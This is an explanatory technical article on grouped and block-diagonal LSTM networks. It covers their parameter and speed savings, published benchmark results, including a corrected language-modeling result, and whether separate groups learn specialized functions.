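# Block-diagonal and grouped LSTMs, and whether their groups specialize

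## LSTMs, block-diagonal weights and what it means for a group to specialize

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network for sequences such as text, speech or music. It processes one item at a time and carries a memory from each item to the next. A grouped (or block-diagonal) LSTM divides that memory into groups of units and has no recurrent weights between groups.

Engineers adopted the design mainly because it has fewer weights and trains faster. But if the groups in a layer cannot exchange information from one step to the next, each might also learn to do a different part of the task, and researchers could then study the network one group at a time. Some researchers treat grouping only as a way to make the network smaller and faster to train. Others expect the groups to learn separate features, and still others consider the separation a handicap and add connections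 to undo it. Judging between these views requires knowing exactly what grouping separates, which takes a little algebra.

### From recurrent networks to the LSTM

A recurrent network keeps a list of $N$ numbers, its hidden state, and recomputes the list at every time step. Write $x_t$ for the input at step $t$, a vector of $M$ numbers (in a language model, these numbers stand for the current word), and $h_t$ for the hidden state. The simplest recurrent layer computes

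$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + R h_{t-1} + b).$$

$W$ is the $N$ by $M$ input matrix, $R$ is the $N$ by $N$ recurrent matrix, and $b$ is a bias vector. Training adjusts all three. The function $\tanh$ maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. Each position in the hidden state is called a unit. The entry of $R$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight on unit $j$'s previous value when computing unit $i$'s next value.

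Networks this simple train badly on long sequences, because the error signal that training sends back through time tends to shrink or blow up as it passes through $R$ again and again. The LSTM gets around this with a second vector, the cell memory $c_t$, which changes by addition:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
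g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + R_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. Strictly, $g_t$ is a candidate value and only the other three are gates, but *Factorization Tricks for LSTM Networks* (Kuchaiev and Ginsburg, 2017) counts all four as gates, which is convenient because they all have the same kind of weights.

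If a unit has a memory of 0.8, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.1 and a candidate of −0.5, its new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.67. With an output gate of 0.5, its hidden value is 0.5 × tanh(0.67), or about 0.29. This calculation uses no other unit's memory. The last two equations work entry by entry, so information can pass between units only through a matrix.

Some LSTMs add peephole connections, which let the cell memory influence the gates directly. In the standard form, which Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) used in *LSTM* as the baseline for comparing eight variants, the peephole weights are vectors. Each cell therefore influences only its own gates, so the peepholes add no connections between groups.

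### Three places where units can mix

The first place is the four input matrices, $W_i$, $W_f$, $W_o$ and $W_g$. If these are dense (any entry may be nonzero), every unit receives the whole input. The second is the four recurrent matrices. Standard software stores the two sets separately. The programming library PyTorch, for example, stacks the input matrices into one array of "input-hidden" weights and the recurrent matrices into another of "hidden-hidden" weights.

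The third place is at the layer's output. Every network has an output stage that turns the top hidden state into a prediction, and it is usually dense. Large LSTMs often also have a projection, a linear map $P$ that shrinks the output before the layer feeds it back to itself and passes it upward, so that $h_t = P(o_t \odot \tanh(c_t))$. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg's language models had 8,192 cells and a projected hidden state of 1,024 numbers. If $P$ is dense, each entry of the projected state can be a weighted sum of the outputs of all the cells, so cells from different groups can mix before the recurrent matrix is applied.

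"Grouped LSTM" can therefore mean more than one thing. *Rethinking Full Connectivity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Van Keirsbilck, Keller and Yang, 2019) divides the recurrent matrices into groups but keeps the input matrices dense. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg's group LSTM (G-LSTM) also splits the input vector and gives each group only its own piece, which separates the groups much more strongly within the layer.

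### Block-diagonal matrices

A block-diagonal matrix is zero except in square blocks along its diagonal. With four units in two groups, a recurrent matrix of this kind looks like this:

$$
R = \begin{pmatrix}
r_{11} & r_{12} & 0 & 0\\
r_{21} & r_{22} & 0 & 0\\
0 & 0 & r_{33} & r_{34}\\
0 & 0 & r_{43} & r_{44}
\end{pmatrix}
$$

When the block-diagonal matrix multiplies a hidden state $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$, the first entry of the result is $r_{11}h_1 + r_{12}h_2$, which doesn't depend on units 3 and 4. The third entry is $r_{33}h_3 + r_{34}h_4$, which doesn't depend on units 1 and 2. In an LSTM, all four recurrent matrices need the same pattern of zeros, because a single dense matrix would let each group influence the others, for example through their forget gates.

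Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *ParaRNN* that a simple recurrent layer with $K$ blocks is exactly $K$ smaller recurrent networks that run in parallel on the same input, and the layer concatenates their hidden states. The same holds for an LSTM layer without a projection.

The saving is easy to count. A dense recurrent matrix has $N^2$ weights. With $K$ equal groups, each block has $N/K$ rows and $N/K$ columns, and there are $K$ blocks:

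$$K \times \left(\frac{N}{K}\right)^2 = \frac{N^2}{K}.$$

An LSTM has four such matrices, so both totals are four times larger and the ratio stays the same. Dense, grouped and diagonal networks then sit on a single scale, on which only $K$ varies. For a layer of 1,024 units:

| Recurrent matrix | Groups $K$ | Units per group | Weights per gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
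| Grouped | 4 | 256 | 262,144 |
| Grouped in pairs | 512 | 2 | 2,048 |
| Diagonal | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |

At the diagonal end each unit receives its own past value and the input, and nothing from its neighbors.

The count covers only the recurrent weights, so the whole layer shrinks by less. In a three-layer LSTM language model from Van Keirsbilck and colleagues, using four groups cut the recurrent weights from 11.2 million to 2.8 million, as the formula predicts. The total number of weights in the recurrent layers fell only from 20.2 million to 11.7 million, because the input matrices did not change.

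A recurrent matrix can be sparse without having groups. Van Keirsbilck and colleagues also tested band matrices, in which each unit connects to itself and a few neighbors on either side. Because these neighborhoods overlap, a signal can travel step by step from one end of the layer to the other.

The factorized LSTM (F-LSTM) has no groups either, although Kuchaiev and Ginsburg introduced it in the same paper as the G-LSTM and for the same purpose. It replaces the one large matrix of input and recurrent weights with a product of two thinner ones. The first reduces the input and the previous hidden state together to $r$ numbers, and the second computes all the gates from those numbers. Every unit can still affect every other, but only through those $r$ numbers. For example, multiplying a column of four nonzero numbers by a row of four nonzero numbers gives a 4 by 4 matrix with no zeros, though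 only eight numbers determine its sixteen entries. The term "factorized" can be confusing, because *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics* (2025) applies it to a network whose hidden variables do evolve in independent groups.

### Early versions, and how far the splitting can go

Both kinds of sparse recurrence are older than their use in LSTMs. Ku and Lee (1992), in *Diagonal recurrent neural network based control using adaptive learning rates*, described a network for controlling machinery in which each hidden neuron fed back only to itself, which they said made training faster. Sivakumar, Robertson and Phillips (1997), in *A modified BPTT algorithm for trajectory learning in block-diagonal recurrent neural networks*, allowed feedback only within pairs of state variables, which makes 2 by 2 blocks. Ordinary training stores the hidden state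 of every time step, but the block structure let them save storage by recomputing those states during the backward pass. In *Online stabilization of block-diagonal recurrent neural networks* (1999), they used the blocks to monitor directly, during training, whether the network was becoming unstable. With a dense matrix, that check requires a computationally intensive calculation at every update. Sivakumar's doctoral thesis, *Architectures and algorithms for stable and constructive learning* (1997), comes closest to the idea of groups with separate jobs. It presents a way to build a network from modules for motions that break down into several simpler ones.

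In the original 1997 LSTM design, a "memory cell block" is a set of cells that share one input gate and one output gate. Cells in different blocks can still connect to one another, so "block" here does not refer to a block-diagonal weight matrix.

Subakan and Smaragdis (2017), in *Diagonal RNNs in Symbolic Music Modeling*, applied diagonal recurrence to the LSTM. Van Keirsbilck and colleagues describe this as a rediscovery. Subakan and Smaragdis trained dense and diagonal networks to predict the next notes on four music datasets, using two training algorithms and 60 random settings for each combination. The best diagonal LSTM beat the best dense one on test data in seven of the eight comparisons. The networks and datasets were small, so having fewer weights may well have helped by preventing overfitting.

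Evidence from speech is less favorable to the diagonal design. Van Keirsbilck and colleagues tried it with the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simplified relative of the LSTM. With 768 units in each of five layers, the diagonal version got 9.69% of characters wrong and the dense version 8.57%. The diagonal version did better, at 8.21%, only after they widened its layers to 1,100 units, giving it about as many weights as the dense version.

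Diagonal LSTMs have since reached the size of large language models. In *ParaRNN* (unrelated to Cai and colleagues' network of the same name), Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained one with about 7 billion parameters. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 9.16. A Transformer, the standard language-model design, scored 9.55 at about the same size, and Mamba2, a recurrent design with a linear update, scored 8.62. Danieli and colleagues write that their simplification turns one recurrent cell with many dimensions into many independent one-dimensional cells, and they leave the dense layers that follow to mix the dimensions. Subakan and Smaragdis had made a similar point about their own networks, which kept a dense input matrix and output layer.

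Cai and colleagues prove that linear networks, those without the squashing functions, can do less with single-unit blocks than with pairs. A 1 by 1 block can only multiply its unit's old value by a fixed number at each step, so the trace of a past input fades steadily or flips sign at each step as it fades. A 2 by 2 block can also rotate its pair of values, which makes the trace rise and fall like a damped wave. Any recurrent matrix of even size and rank at least two can be approximated arbitrarily closely by a matrix that becomes block-diagonal, with 2 by 2 blocks, after a change of coordinates. This is not true for 1 by 1 blocks, which would make the matrix diagonal.

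The change of coordinates preserves the behavior of a linear network exactly, but generally not that of a nonlinear one, because $\tanh$ and $\sigma$ act on each unit separately and so depend on the choice of coordinates. Cai and colleagues offer the step to nonlinear networks only as an approximation. Even in the linear case, the theorem doesn't establish whether the resulting pairs perform functions a person would recognize, since nearly every matrix splits up in this way, including one filled with random numbers.

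### Separation is not specialization

Groups are structurally separate when no weights connect them, which anyone can check by looking at the weight matrices before training. A group specializes if it does an identifiable part of the task that the other groups do not do. Van Keirsbilck and colleagues briefly link the two ideas when they write that a grouped network allows "specialization across groups". However, their language and speech experiments compare error rates and numbers of weights, which cannot show what any one group is doing.

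Suppose a two-unit LSTM has learned to track whether a quotation is open in a text. The value in its memory rises at the opening quotation mark and falls back at the closing one. We can build a four-unit layer from two copies of this LSTM, one in each block of the matrix drawn above, with both copies receiving the same text and the output layer averaging them. Every weight between the two groups is zero, so they are completely separate, but they hold the same numbers at every step and do the same job. Deleting one group and doubling the other's output weights would leave every prediction unchanged.

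Groups are unlikely to become exact copies in practice, because training starts from random weights, but they could still become near-copies. Ordinary training scores the predictions and does not penalize two groups for tracking the same thing. Some duplication might even help, if averaging two noisy estimates gives a better one. Specialization can also occur without separate groups. In a dense network, one set of units could track quotations and another the length of the sentence, even with many weights connecting them. Researchers have to examine the trained groups to find out whether they have specialized or duplicated each other, for example by removing one and seeing which predictions get worse.

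If the groups are separate, a person trying to understand the network part by part can work out a group's next state from that group's own past and the layer's input, without looking at the other groups. Understanding one group this way is useful on its own only if the groups also specialize. Otherwise, every group may do the same job, or one job may be spread over several groups, so that no single group makes sense alone.

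## Grouping as a way to save parameters: factorized and group LSTMs

Kuchaiev and Ginsburg, at Nvidia, introduced the group LSTM mainly to train large networks faster. The LSTMs they were working with had millions of weights and took weeks to train on several graphics processors (GPUs). They borrowed the idea of groups from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network whose designers had divided some layers in two to split the network between two GPUs.

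When grouping is used to save parameters, a block-diagonal matrix replaces a dense one, and it doesn't matter what the individual groups learn as long as the whole network predicts well. The savings are easy to calculate exactly, but the benchmark results need more care because Kuchaiev and Ginsburg later found that their first ones were wrong.

### Two ways to shrink the same matrix

Both of their designs start from an LSTM with $n$ cells and a projected hidden state of $p$ numbers. Let the layer's input also have $p$ numbers. At each time step the layer joins the input and the previous hidden state into one vector of $2p$ numbers, and a single matrix $W$ turns that vector into the $4n$ values of the four gates. ($W$ is just the input matrices and the recurrent matrices written as one.) It has

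$$4n \times 2p = 8np$$

weights. At Kuchaiev and Ginsburg's sizes, $n$ = 8,192 and $p$ = 1,024, $W$ has 32,768 rows and 2,048 columns, or 67,108,864 weights. Multiplying by it takes up most of the layer's computation.

The F-LSTM replaces $W$ with the product of $W_2$ ($4n$ by $r$) and $W_1$ ($r$ by $2p$), which together have

$$2pr + 4nr = r(2p + 4n)$$

weights. With $r$ = 512 this comes to 512 × 34,816 = 17,825,792, about 27% of the original. The network never stores the full matrix, because training adjusts the two factors from the start. The bet is that a good $W$ would have been close to a matrix of rank $r$ anyway, meaning one whose outputs all depend on just $r$ combinations of the inputs. The saving disappears once $r$ passes 1,927, where the two thin matrices together start to outweigh $W$.

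In the G-LSTM, each of the $k$ groups receives only its own pieces of the input and the hidden state, $2p/k$ numbers in all, and computes the $4n/k$ gate values for its own cells. Together the groups have

$$k \times \frac{4n}{k} \times \frac{2p}{k} = \frac{8np}{k}$$

weights. With four groups, each group's matrix turns 512 numbers into 8,192 and has about 4.2 million weights, which makes 16,777,216 for all four. Splitting the input matters a lot here. If the four groups had separate recurrent weights but each received the whole input, they would still need about 42 million.

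| Version | Weights in $W$ | Share of dense $W$ | Weights in both LSTM layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 67,108,864 | 100% | 151,060,480 |
| F-LSTM, $r$ = 512 | 17,825,792 | 27% | 52,494,336 |
| G-LSTM, 2 groups | 33,554,432 | 50% | 83,951,616 |
| G-LSTM, 4 groups | 16,777,216 | 25% | 50,397,184 |
| G-LSTM, 8 groups | 8,388,608 | 12.5% | 33,619,968 |

The last column covers the two LSTM layers of Kuchaiev and Ginsburg's language model, including the biases and the projections. They left the projection undivided, so its $np$ weights (8.4 million per layer) stay the same however many groups there are. With eight groups, the projection has as many weights as all the gate matrices together. Doubling the groups to 16 would shrink the layer by only a quarter.

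Even when the LSTM layers are dense, they hold only a small part of the model's weights. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg took their baseline from *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016), where it has about 1.8 billion weights. Most of these are in two tables, one for reading words in and one for predicting them, each with an entry for every one of roughly 793,000 words. Dividing the LSTM layers into four groups therefore shrinks the whole model by less than 6%.

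Dividing the LSTM into groups does save arithmetic, because the network uses every LSTM weight for each word of text. It looks up only one row of the input table per word, and during training it scores a sample of 8,192 words instead of the full vocabulary. When several GPUs train one model, they also have fewer LSTM updates to send each other.

### One week on four GPUs

Kuchaiev and Ginsburg tested their designs on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a collection of about 0.8 billion words with the sentences in shuffled order. The measure was perplexity. If a model gives the $i$-th word of a test text the probability $p(w_i)$, based on the words before it, then over $T$ words

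$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p(w_i)\right).$$

A model that always spread its probability evenly over 35 words, with the right one among them, would score 35.

Each model trained for one week on four Nvidia V100 GPUs. For each weight update, each GPU processed 256 sequences of 20 words, so one update used 20,480 words.

| Model | Weights in LSTM layers | Updates in a week | Words per second | Perplexity |
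|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense baseline | 151.1 million | 0.99 million | 33,800 | 35.1 |
| F-LSTM, $r$ = 512 | 52.5 million | 1.67 million | 56,500 | 36.3 |
| G-LSTM, 2 groups | 84.0 million | 1.37 million | 47,100 | 36.0 |
| G-LSTM, 4 groups | 50.4 million | 1.65 million | 56,000 | 40.6 |
| G-LSTM, 8 groups | 33.6 million | 1.70 million | 58,500 | 39.4 |

The perplexities come from the paper's final version (February 2018). The update counts and speeds come from the project's code repository, *F-LM*, on Kuchaiev's account (okuchaiev), because some of the paper's figures for these are inconsistent.

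The dense network had the lowest perplexity. The two-group network came within 0.9 points of it with 44% fewer LSTM weights, and the F-LSTM came within 1.2 points with 65% fewer. On these figures the F-LSTM looks like the better trade-off, since it had almost the same perplexity as the two-group network but ran faster and had far fewer weights.

The smaller networks stayed close to the dense one because they trained faster. In Kuchaiev and Ginsburg's training curves, the model with more weights is ahead after the same number of updates, so a smaller network can only make up the difference by fitting more updates into the same time. In a week of training, the F-LSTM went through the text about 43 times and the dense network about 25 times.

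The case for both designs therefore rests on comparing them with the dense model after equal training time. A team with a fixed number of GPU hours might well choose one of them, but would have less reason to if it could train until the model stopped improving, at least with this much text. A week on four GPUs was not enough for the dense model to reach its best, since Jozefowicz and colleagues had trained it to a perplexity of 30.6.

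The speed gains also shrink as the number of groups grows. Going from four groups to eight removed another third of the LSTM weights but raised the speed by only about 4%.

### A record and its correction

Kuchaiev and Ginsburg made stronger claims in the first version of their paper, in 2017. After one week of training on eight older P100 GPUs, the dense network reached a perplexity of 31.0, the F-LSTM 28.11 and the four-group network 28.17. The four-group network reached 24.29 after a second week, which they reported as a record for a single model, and 23.36 after a third.

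In a repository notice, okuchaiev wrote that on February 6, 2018, they found an issue with their experimental setup that made the paper's perplexities "invalid". In the final version they replaced the results and dropped the claim to a record. They thanked Scott Gray and Ciprian Chelba, one of the benchmark's creators, for finding errors.

The correction reversed the main result. At equal time, the four-group network went from 2.8 points better than the dense one to 5.5 points worse. It also went from tying with the F-LSTM, which has nearly the same number of weights and runs at nearly the same speed, to trailing it by 4.3 points. If that gap is real, a shortage of weights can't explain it. The cause would have to be the separation between groups, as researchers who reorder units between layers to reconnect the groups would expect.

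The update counts in the final paper give reason to doubt its four-group and eight-group results, though. For four groups, a week of training at 56,000 words per second allows about 1.65 million updates, which matches the repository's figure, but the paper lists 1.128 million. For eight groups, the stated speed allows about 1.7 million, but the paper lists 850,400. At those speeds, the two runs would have lasted less than five days and about three and a half days, not a week. The paper's two counts also appear in the older table, where they belong respectively to the four-group network and a sixteen-group network, trained on the older machine.

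They may be leftovers that nobody replaced, in which case the perplexities beside them could still be right. But eight groups also beat four, with fewer weights and hardly any more updates, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the training curves. This result is hard to interpret because there is only one figure per model and no repeated runs.

The two-group and F-LSTM results are safer evidence. The final paper's speed for two groups, 41,700 words per second, also looks wrong, but its update count is consistent with the repository's figure of 47,100. These results support a more modest claim than the original, that a large LSTM can do without roughly half to two thirds of the weights in its recurrent layers and have a perplexity about 3% higher after a week of training.

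### Using the saving to add units

Whereas Kuchaiev and Ginsburg kept the number of cells fixed and reduced the number of weights, Demeester, Deleu and colleagues (2018), in *Predefined Sparseness in Recurrent Sequence Models*, widened the network without adding weights. They started from a well-tuned language model with three LSTM layers of up to 1,150 units each and 24 million weights in total. They widened the layers by half, to as many as 1,725 units, which would have required 46 million weights with dense matrices. To keep the total at 24 million, they divided each layer into three groups and gave each group only about 56% of the layer's input, in overlapping portions.

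They trained each version five times on the Penn Treebank, a text collection about a thousandth the size of the One Billion Word data. The grouped network averaged a perplexity of 57.9 and the dense one 58.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. After an extra round of training, the dense network was slightly better, with a perplexity of 56.6 compared with 57.0 for the grouped one.

The wider network overfitted more, especially in the extra round. Demeester and colleagues kept the regularization settings that others chose for the dense model, so better settings might have helped the grouped one. The result is close to a tie, but it's still useful because the repeated runs show how large a difference chance alone could produce.

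Their second experiment measured how many of the Penn Treebank's 930,000 training tokens (words and other symbols) a network could memorize with all regularization switched off. The full dense model memorized them all. When the model was cut to 7.07 million weights, a dense network with half the units made 67 mistakes in every 10,000 predictions, while a grouped network that kept all 1,150 units made only 5. At 3.59 million weights, the dense network did better, with 81.5% of its predictions correct against the grouped network's 76.4%. At that size, the grouped network's middle layer had only about one in ten of its possible recurrent connections.

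The recitation test also suggests that the groups store at least partly different information. If the groups in a layer were near-copies of each other, the layer could store little more than a single group, and the grouped network should have done much worse than the narrower dense one. At 7.07 million weights, it did better. The result does not show that each group has a function a person could name.

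Demeester and colleagues prefer to give every group the entire input, which makes the layer a set of small LSTMs that standard software can already run quickly. Giving each group a separate slice of the input saves the most weights, but then an input can influence only one group in the layer.

### From groups to single units

Van Keirsbilck and colleagues cut much further. They trained their three-layer language model, with 1,150 units per layer, on the Penn Treebank using six different recurrent matrices:

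| Recurrent matrix | Recurrent weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 11.2 million | 65.09 |
| Band, 460 connections per unit | 4.05 million | 64.06 |
| Four groups | 2.80 million | 63.81 |
| Band, 105 connections per unit | 1.11 million | 63.85 |
| Band, 23 connections per unit | 243,000 | 63.70 |
| Diagonal | 10,800 | 65.02 |

The diagonal network has about a thousandth of the dense network's recurrent weights and the same perplexity. All the versions in between have slightly lower perplexity than either. Among the band matrices, adding connections raised the perplexity slightly, and Van Keirsbilck and colleagues concluded that limiting the connections acts as a regularizer. That explanation fits the Penn Treebank, which is small enough that overfitting is the main problem. There is less reason to expect the same benefit on the One Billion Word Benchmark, where Jozefowicz and colleagues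 say overfitting is not the main limitation.

These gains are also smaller than they look. The table shows a single run per network, and the dense baseline is weak. Demeester and colleagues got 58.8 from a dense network built on the same public training code, so careful tuning can improve the score by several times the 1.3-point gap between four groups and the dense matrix here.

The Penn Treebank was also the only dataset on which Van Keirsbilck and colleagues tested groups of several units. Their other experiments compare dense recurrent matrices with diagonal and band ones. One experiment used TIMIT, a set of 5.4 hours of speech, and the network had to identify the speech sound in each short slice of audio. A dense LSTM got 78.3% right, a diagonal one got 77.6%, and a band one got 78.8% with a fifth of the dense LSTM's recurrent weights.

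In the larger speech experiment, the dense network got 8.57% of characters wrong. The band network got 9.87% wrong at the same width, and 8.08% with wider layers that gave it about as many weights in total as the dense network. The diagonal network also needed wider layers to beat the dense one.

Van Keirsbilck and colleagues converted the last part of an image-recognition network into a recurrent layer and trained it to sort video clips into 101 kinds of action. The dense LSTM version reached 93.2% accuracy with 20.2 million recurrent weights, and the diagonal version reached 92.7% with 3.4 million. A band version matched the dense version's accuracy with 5 million. The image network had already learned to recognize objects from a large set of photographs, so the recurrent layer may have had little left to learn.

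These experiments are fairly good evidence that dense recurrent matrices are wasteful. The sparse networks often perform slightly worse than dense ones of equal width, but they tend to catch up when they can use the saved weights for extra units. They can also be much faster. In a timing test on a simple recurrent layer of 512 units, the diagonal version processed a batch in 0.9 milliseconds and the dense version took 8.2.

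### How small a group can be

Groups of one unit use the fewest weights, but they are too small for some tasks, at least in linear recurrent networks. Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026) tested such networks in *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*. In one task, each input is an instruction to shuffle a few objects, and after every shuffle the network has to give the arrangement that results from all the shuffles so far.

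With two objects, every recurrent design in this experiment succeeded. With five objects there are 120 possible arrangements, and the order of the shuffles matters. Mamba2, the linear design from the language-model comparison above, scored 26% on this version, while an LSTM solved it completely. A linear network with dense blocks of five units also solved it, with as few as 200,000 parameters. Earlier theoretical work had predicted that diagonal linear networks would struggle, because they need more layers as the sequence gets longer.

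Dividing the state into blocks was not enough by itself. Dubinin and colleagues also built a network in which each block held the recent values of one unit, so each unit mixed only with its own past. Its performance got worse as the number of objects grew, and larger blocks didn't help. The task seems to require several units that can exchange values within a block. A shuffle of five objects is a 5 by 5 matrix, which a dense block of five units can represent directly.

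An LSTM is not linear, so these limits don't apply to it unchanged. In Danieli and colleagues' test, a single layer of their diagonal LSTM learned to track parity (whether a count is odd or even) with 100% accuracy, while Mamba2 scored 51%, about chance. But parity takes only one bit of memory, which one unit can hold, so the result gives little evidence about whether isolated units could track five shuffled objects.

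This puts a lower limit on the size of a group. A layer can have many small groups, but when a task needs several values to change together from one step to the next, some group may have to be large enough to hold them all. Dubinin and colleagues measured accuracy on the whole task, but not which blocks did the tracking.

### A saving that does not depend on specialization

The savings from grouping don't require the groups to do different things. The parameter count, $8np/k$, is the same whether four groups track four different features of the text or all track the same one, and the multiplications take a GPU equally long. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg postulate that parts of the input and hidden state form independent features, but the savings don't depend on this being true.

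A grouped network's low perplexity is not evidence that its groups have divided up the task. The F-LSTM has no groups, yet with about as many weights as the four-group network, it did equally well in the 2017 results and better in the corrected ones.

Grouping can save parameters whether or not the groups specialize, so viewing it as a saving gives no reason to expect specialization, though it doesn't rule it out. This view also gives engineers little reason to look for specialization. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg, like Demeester and colleagues, reported the whole network's predictive performance and number of weights, but did not examine what individual groups had learned.

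## Grouping as a way to save time: recurrent heads in current networks

Kuchaiev and Ginsburg wanted to shorten training, and much newer networks use block-diagonal recurrent matrices for the same reason. Designers now usually call the groups heads, after the Transformer's attention heads, and surround them with dense layers. They hope to speed up the recurrent step, which is the slowest part of the network. An LSTM must finish one word before it starts the next, so a delay at each step adds up over the whole text.

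The main example is the sLSTM, a revised LSTM cell. Beck, Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *xLSTM* as one of two cells for large language models.

### The sLSTM cell

An ordinary input gate can't exceed 1, which makes it hard for an LSTM to replace a stored value in a single step. The LSTM did poorly on a test that requires such replacement. In the test, a network receives a reference vector and then a series of other vectors, each paired with a number. It must output the number paired with the vector most similar to the reference so far, so it has to overwrite its stored answer whenever a closer match arrives.

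The sLSTM computes its input gate with an exponential, which has no upper limit, and adds a second running total, the normalizer state $n_t$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \exp(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t\\
n_t &= f_t \odot n_{t-1} + i_t\\
h_t &= o_t \odot (c_t / n_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The output gate and the candidate $g_t$ work as before, and the forget gate can use either $\sigma$ or an exponential. The memory $c_t$ is the sum of all the candidates so far, each weighted by its input gate and every later forget gate. The normalizer is the sum of those weights. Dividing the memory by the normalizer gives a weighted average of the candidates, which stays between −1 and 1 however large the gates become.

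Suppose a unit has $c$ = 0.8 and $n$ = 1, so its average is 0.8. The next candidate is −0.5 and the forget gate is 0.9. If the sum inside the exponential is 3, the input gate is about 20.1 and the new average is −0.44, so the candidate has almost replaced the old average. If the sum is −3, the gate is about 0.05 and the average only falls to 0.73.

Exponentials can grow too large for the computer to store, so the cell also keeps a stabilizer state. This state scales $c_t$ and $n_t$ down by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

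As in an ordinary LSTM, units can affect each other only through the four recurrent matrices. Each matrix is block-diagonal, with one block per head.

### Dense layers around the heads

Beck and colleagues put the sLSTM inside a residual block, meaning that the block adds its result to its own input instead of replacing it. With four heads, the steps run in this order:

| Step | What it does | Do heads mix? |
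|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | Rescales the whole vector using its mean and variance | Only through those two numbers |
| Input weights | Compute the input's contribution to the four gates, in four diagonal blocks | No |
| Recurrence | Updates the memory, in the same four blocks | No |
| GroupNorm | Rescales each head's output separately | No |
| Gated MLP | Widens the vector by a third and shrinks it again, with dense layers | Yes |
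| Addition | Adds the result to the block's input, unit by unit | No |

A short convolution can come before the input weights. It combines each number with its own values at the three previous steps, so it doesn't mix heads either.

This design is closer to Kuchaiev and Ginsburg's G-LSTM than to the grouped layers of Van Keirsbilck and colleagues, because each head receives only its own part of the input. The gated MLP (a small feedforward network that processes each time step separately) is the only dense step, and it gives the next block's heads a mixture of all four heads' outputs.

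### Why separate heads suit a GPU

An Nvidia H100 GPU has 132 processors. Each has a small amount of fast memory, and they all share a large main memory that is roughly a tenth as fast. To multiply a dense recurrent matrix by the hidden state, the GPU gives each processor some of the rows, which it uses to compute its part of the new hidden state. At the next time step, however, every processor needs the whole hidden state. As Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *M²RNN*, for every word the processors must write their parts to main memory, wait for the others and read the whole state back.

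With separate heads, a processor that holds one head's weights also computes everything that head needs for its next step, so it can run through the whole sequence without waiting for the other heads.

*FlashRNN* (Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, 2024) describes software for running LSTMs and sLSTMs this way, but the weights have to fit in the processors' registers, their fastest memory. For a layer of 768 units, the four dense recurrent matrices have 2,359,296 weights. At two bytes each, they take up 4.7 megabytes, enough to fill the registers of 18 processors. If the layer has 12 heads of 64 units, each head's weights take up only 32 kilobytes, an eighth of one processor's registers.

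Pöppel and colleagues wrote one version of the program in which processors do not communicate, so each head must fit on a single processor. On an H100, that limits a head to 64 units during training. With heads of 16 or 32 units, this version ran about twice as fast as their more general one, which can spread a large head over several processors.

Grouping saves less time when batches are very small. The GPU's matrix units multiply blocks of at least a certain size, typically 16 by 16, and the software fills each block by processing many sequences together. When there are too few sequences, it pads the block with zeros. Mishra and colleagues avoid the padding by making the hidden state a matrix, so that even one sequence fills a block.

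### One head against twelve

Pöppel and colleagues tested how heads affect language models with 12 blocks of width 768. They replaced a Transformer's attention layers with LSTM or sLSTM layers and trained each version on 15 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a collection of mostly web text. They used eight GPUs, first H100s and then the older A100s.

| Network | Heads | Parameters | Hours (H100) | Hours (A100) | Perplexity (H100) |
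|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 190 million | 9.9 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
| LSTM | 12 | 164 million | 5.9 | 7.8 | 22.2 |
| sLSTM | 1 | 190 million | 10.1 | 15.3 | 21.3 |
| sLSTM | 12 | 164 million | 6.8 | 8.0 | 21.7 |
| Transformer | 12 | 162 million | 2.9 | 6.3 | 17.9 |

The recurrent matrices account for the whole difference in parameters. With one head, each layer has four matrices of 768² weights, and twelve heads remove eleven twelfths of them:

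$$12 \times 4 \times 768^2 \times \frac{11}{12} = 25{,}952{,}256.$$

That matches the drop from 190 million to 164 million, so the rest of the network, including its dense layers, stayed the same size. Dividing the layers into heads removed 92% of the recurrent weights but only 14% of the model's parameters.

Using twelve heads instead of one barely raised the LSTM's perplexity. Pöppel and colleagues trained each network with two versions of their program on both kinds of GPU. The LSTM's perplexity was between 21.9 and 22.1 with one head and between 22.1 and 22.3 with twelve. The sLSTM's perplexity rose more, by 0.4 points, or about 2%, in all four comparisons. The runs don't measure how much the results vary with different random starting weights, but a gap that appears four times is unlikely to come from rounding.

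Twelve heads cut the LSTM's training time by 40% on H100s and by about half on A100s. Fast memory explains only part of this speedup. The program in the table loads the recurrent weights once per sequence, while the alternative version reloads them at every step. On H100s, the heads helped the alternative much less, cutting its time from 10.8 hours to 9.6. But on A100s they helped it just as much, cutting its time from 15.1 hours to 7.7, so the main benefit there must have come from having smaller matrices to load and multiply.

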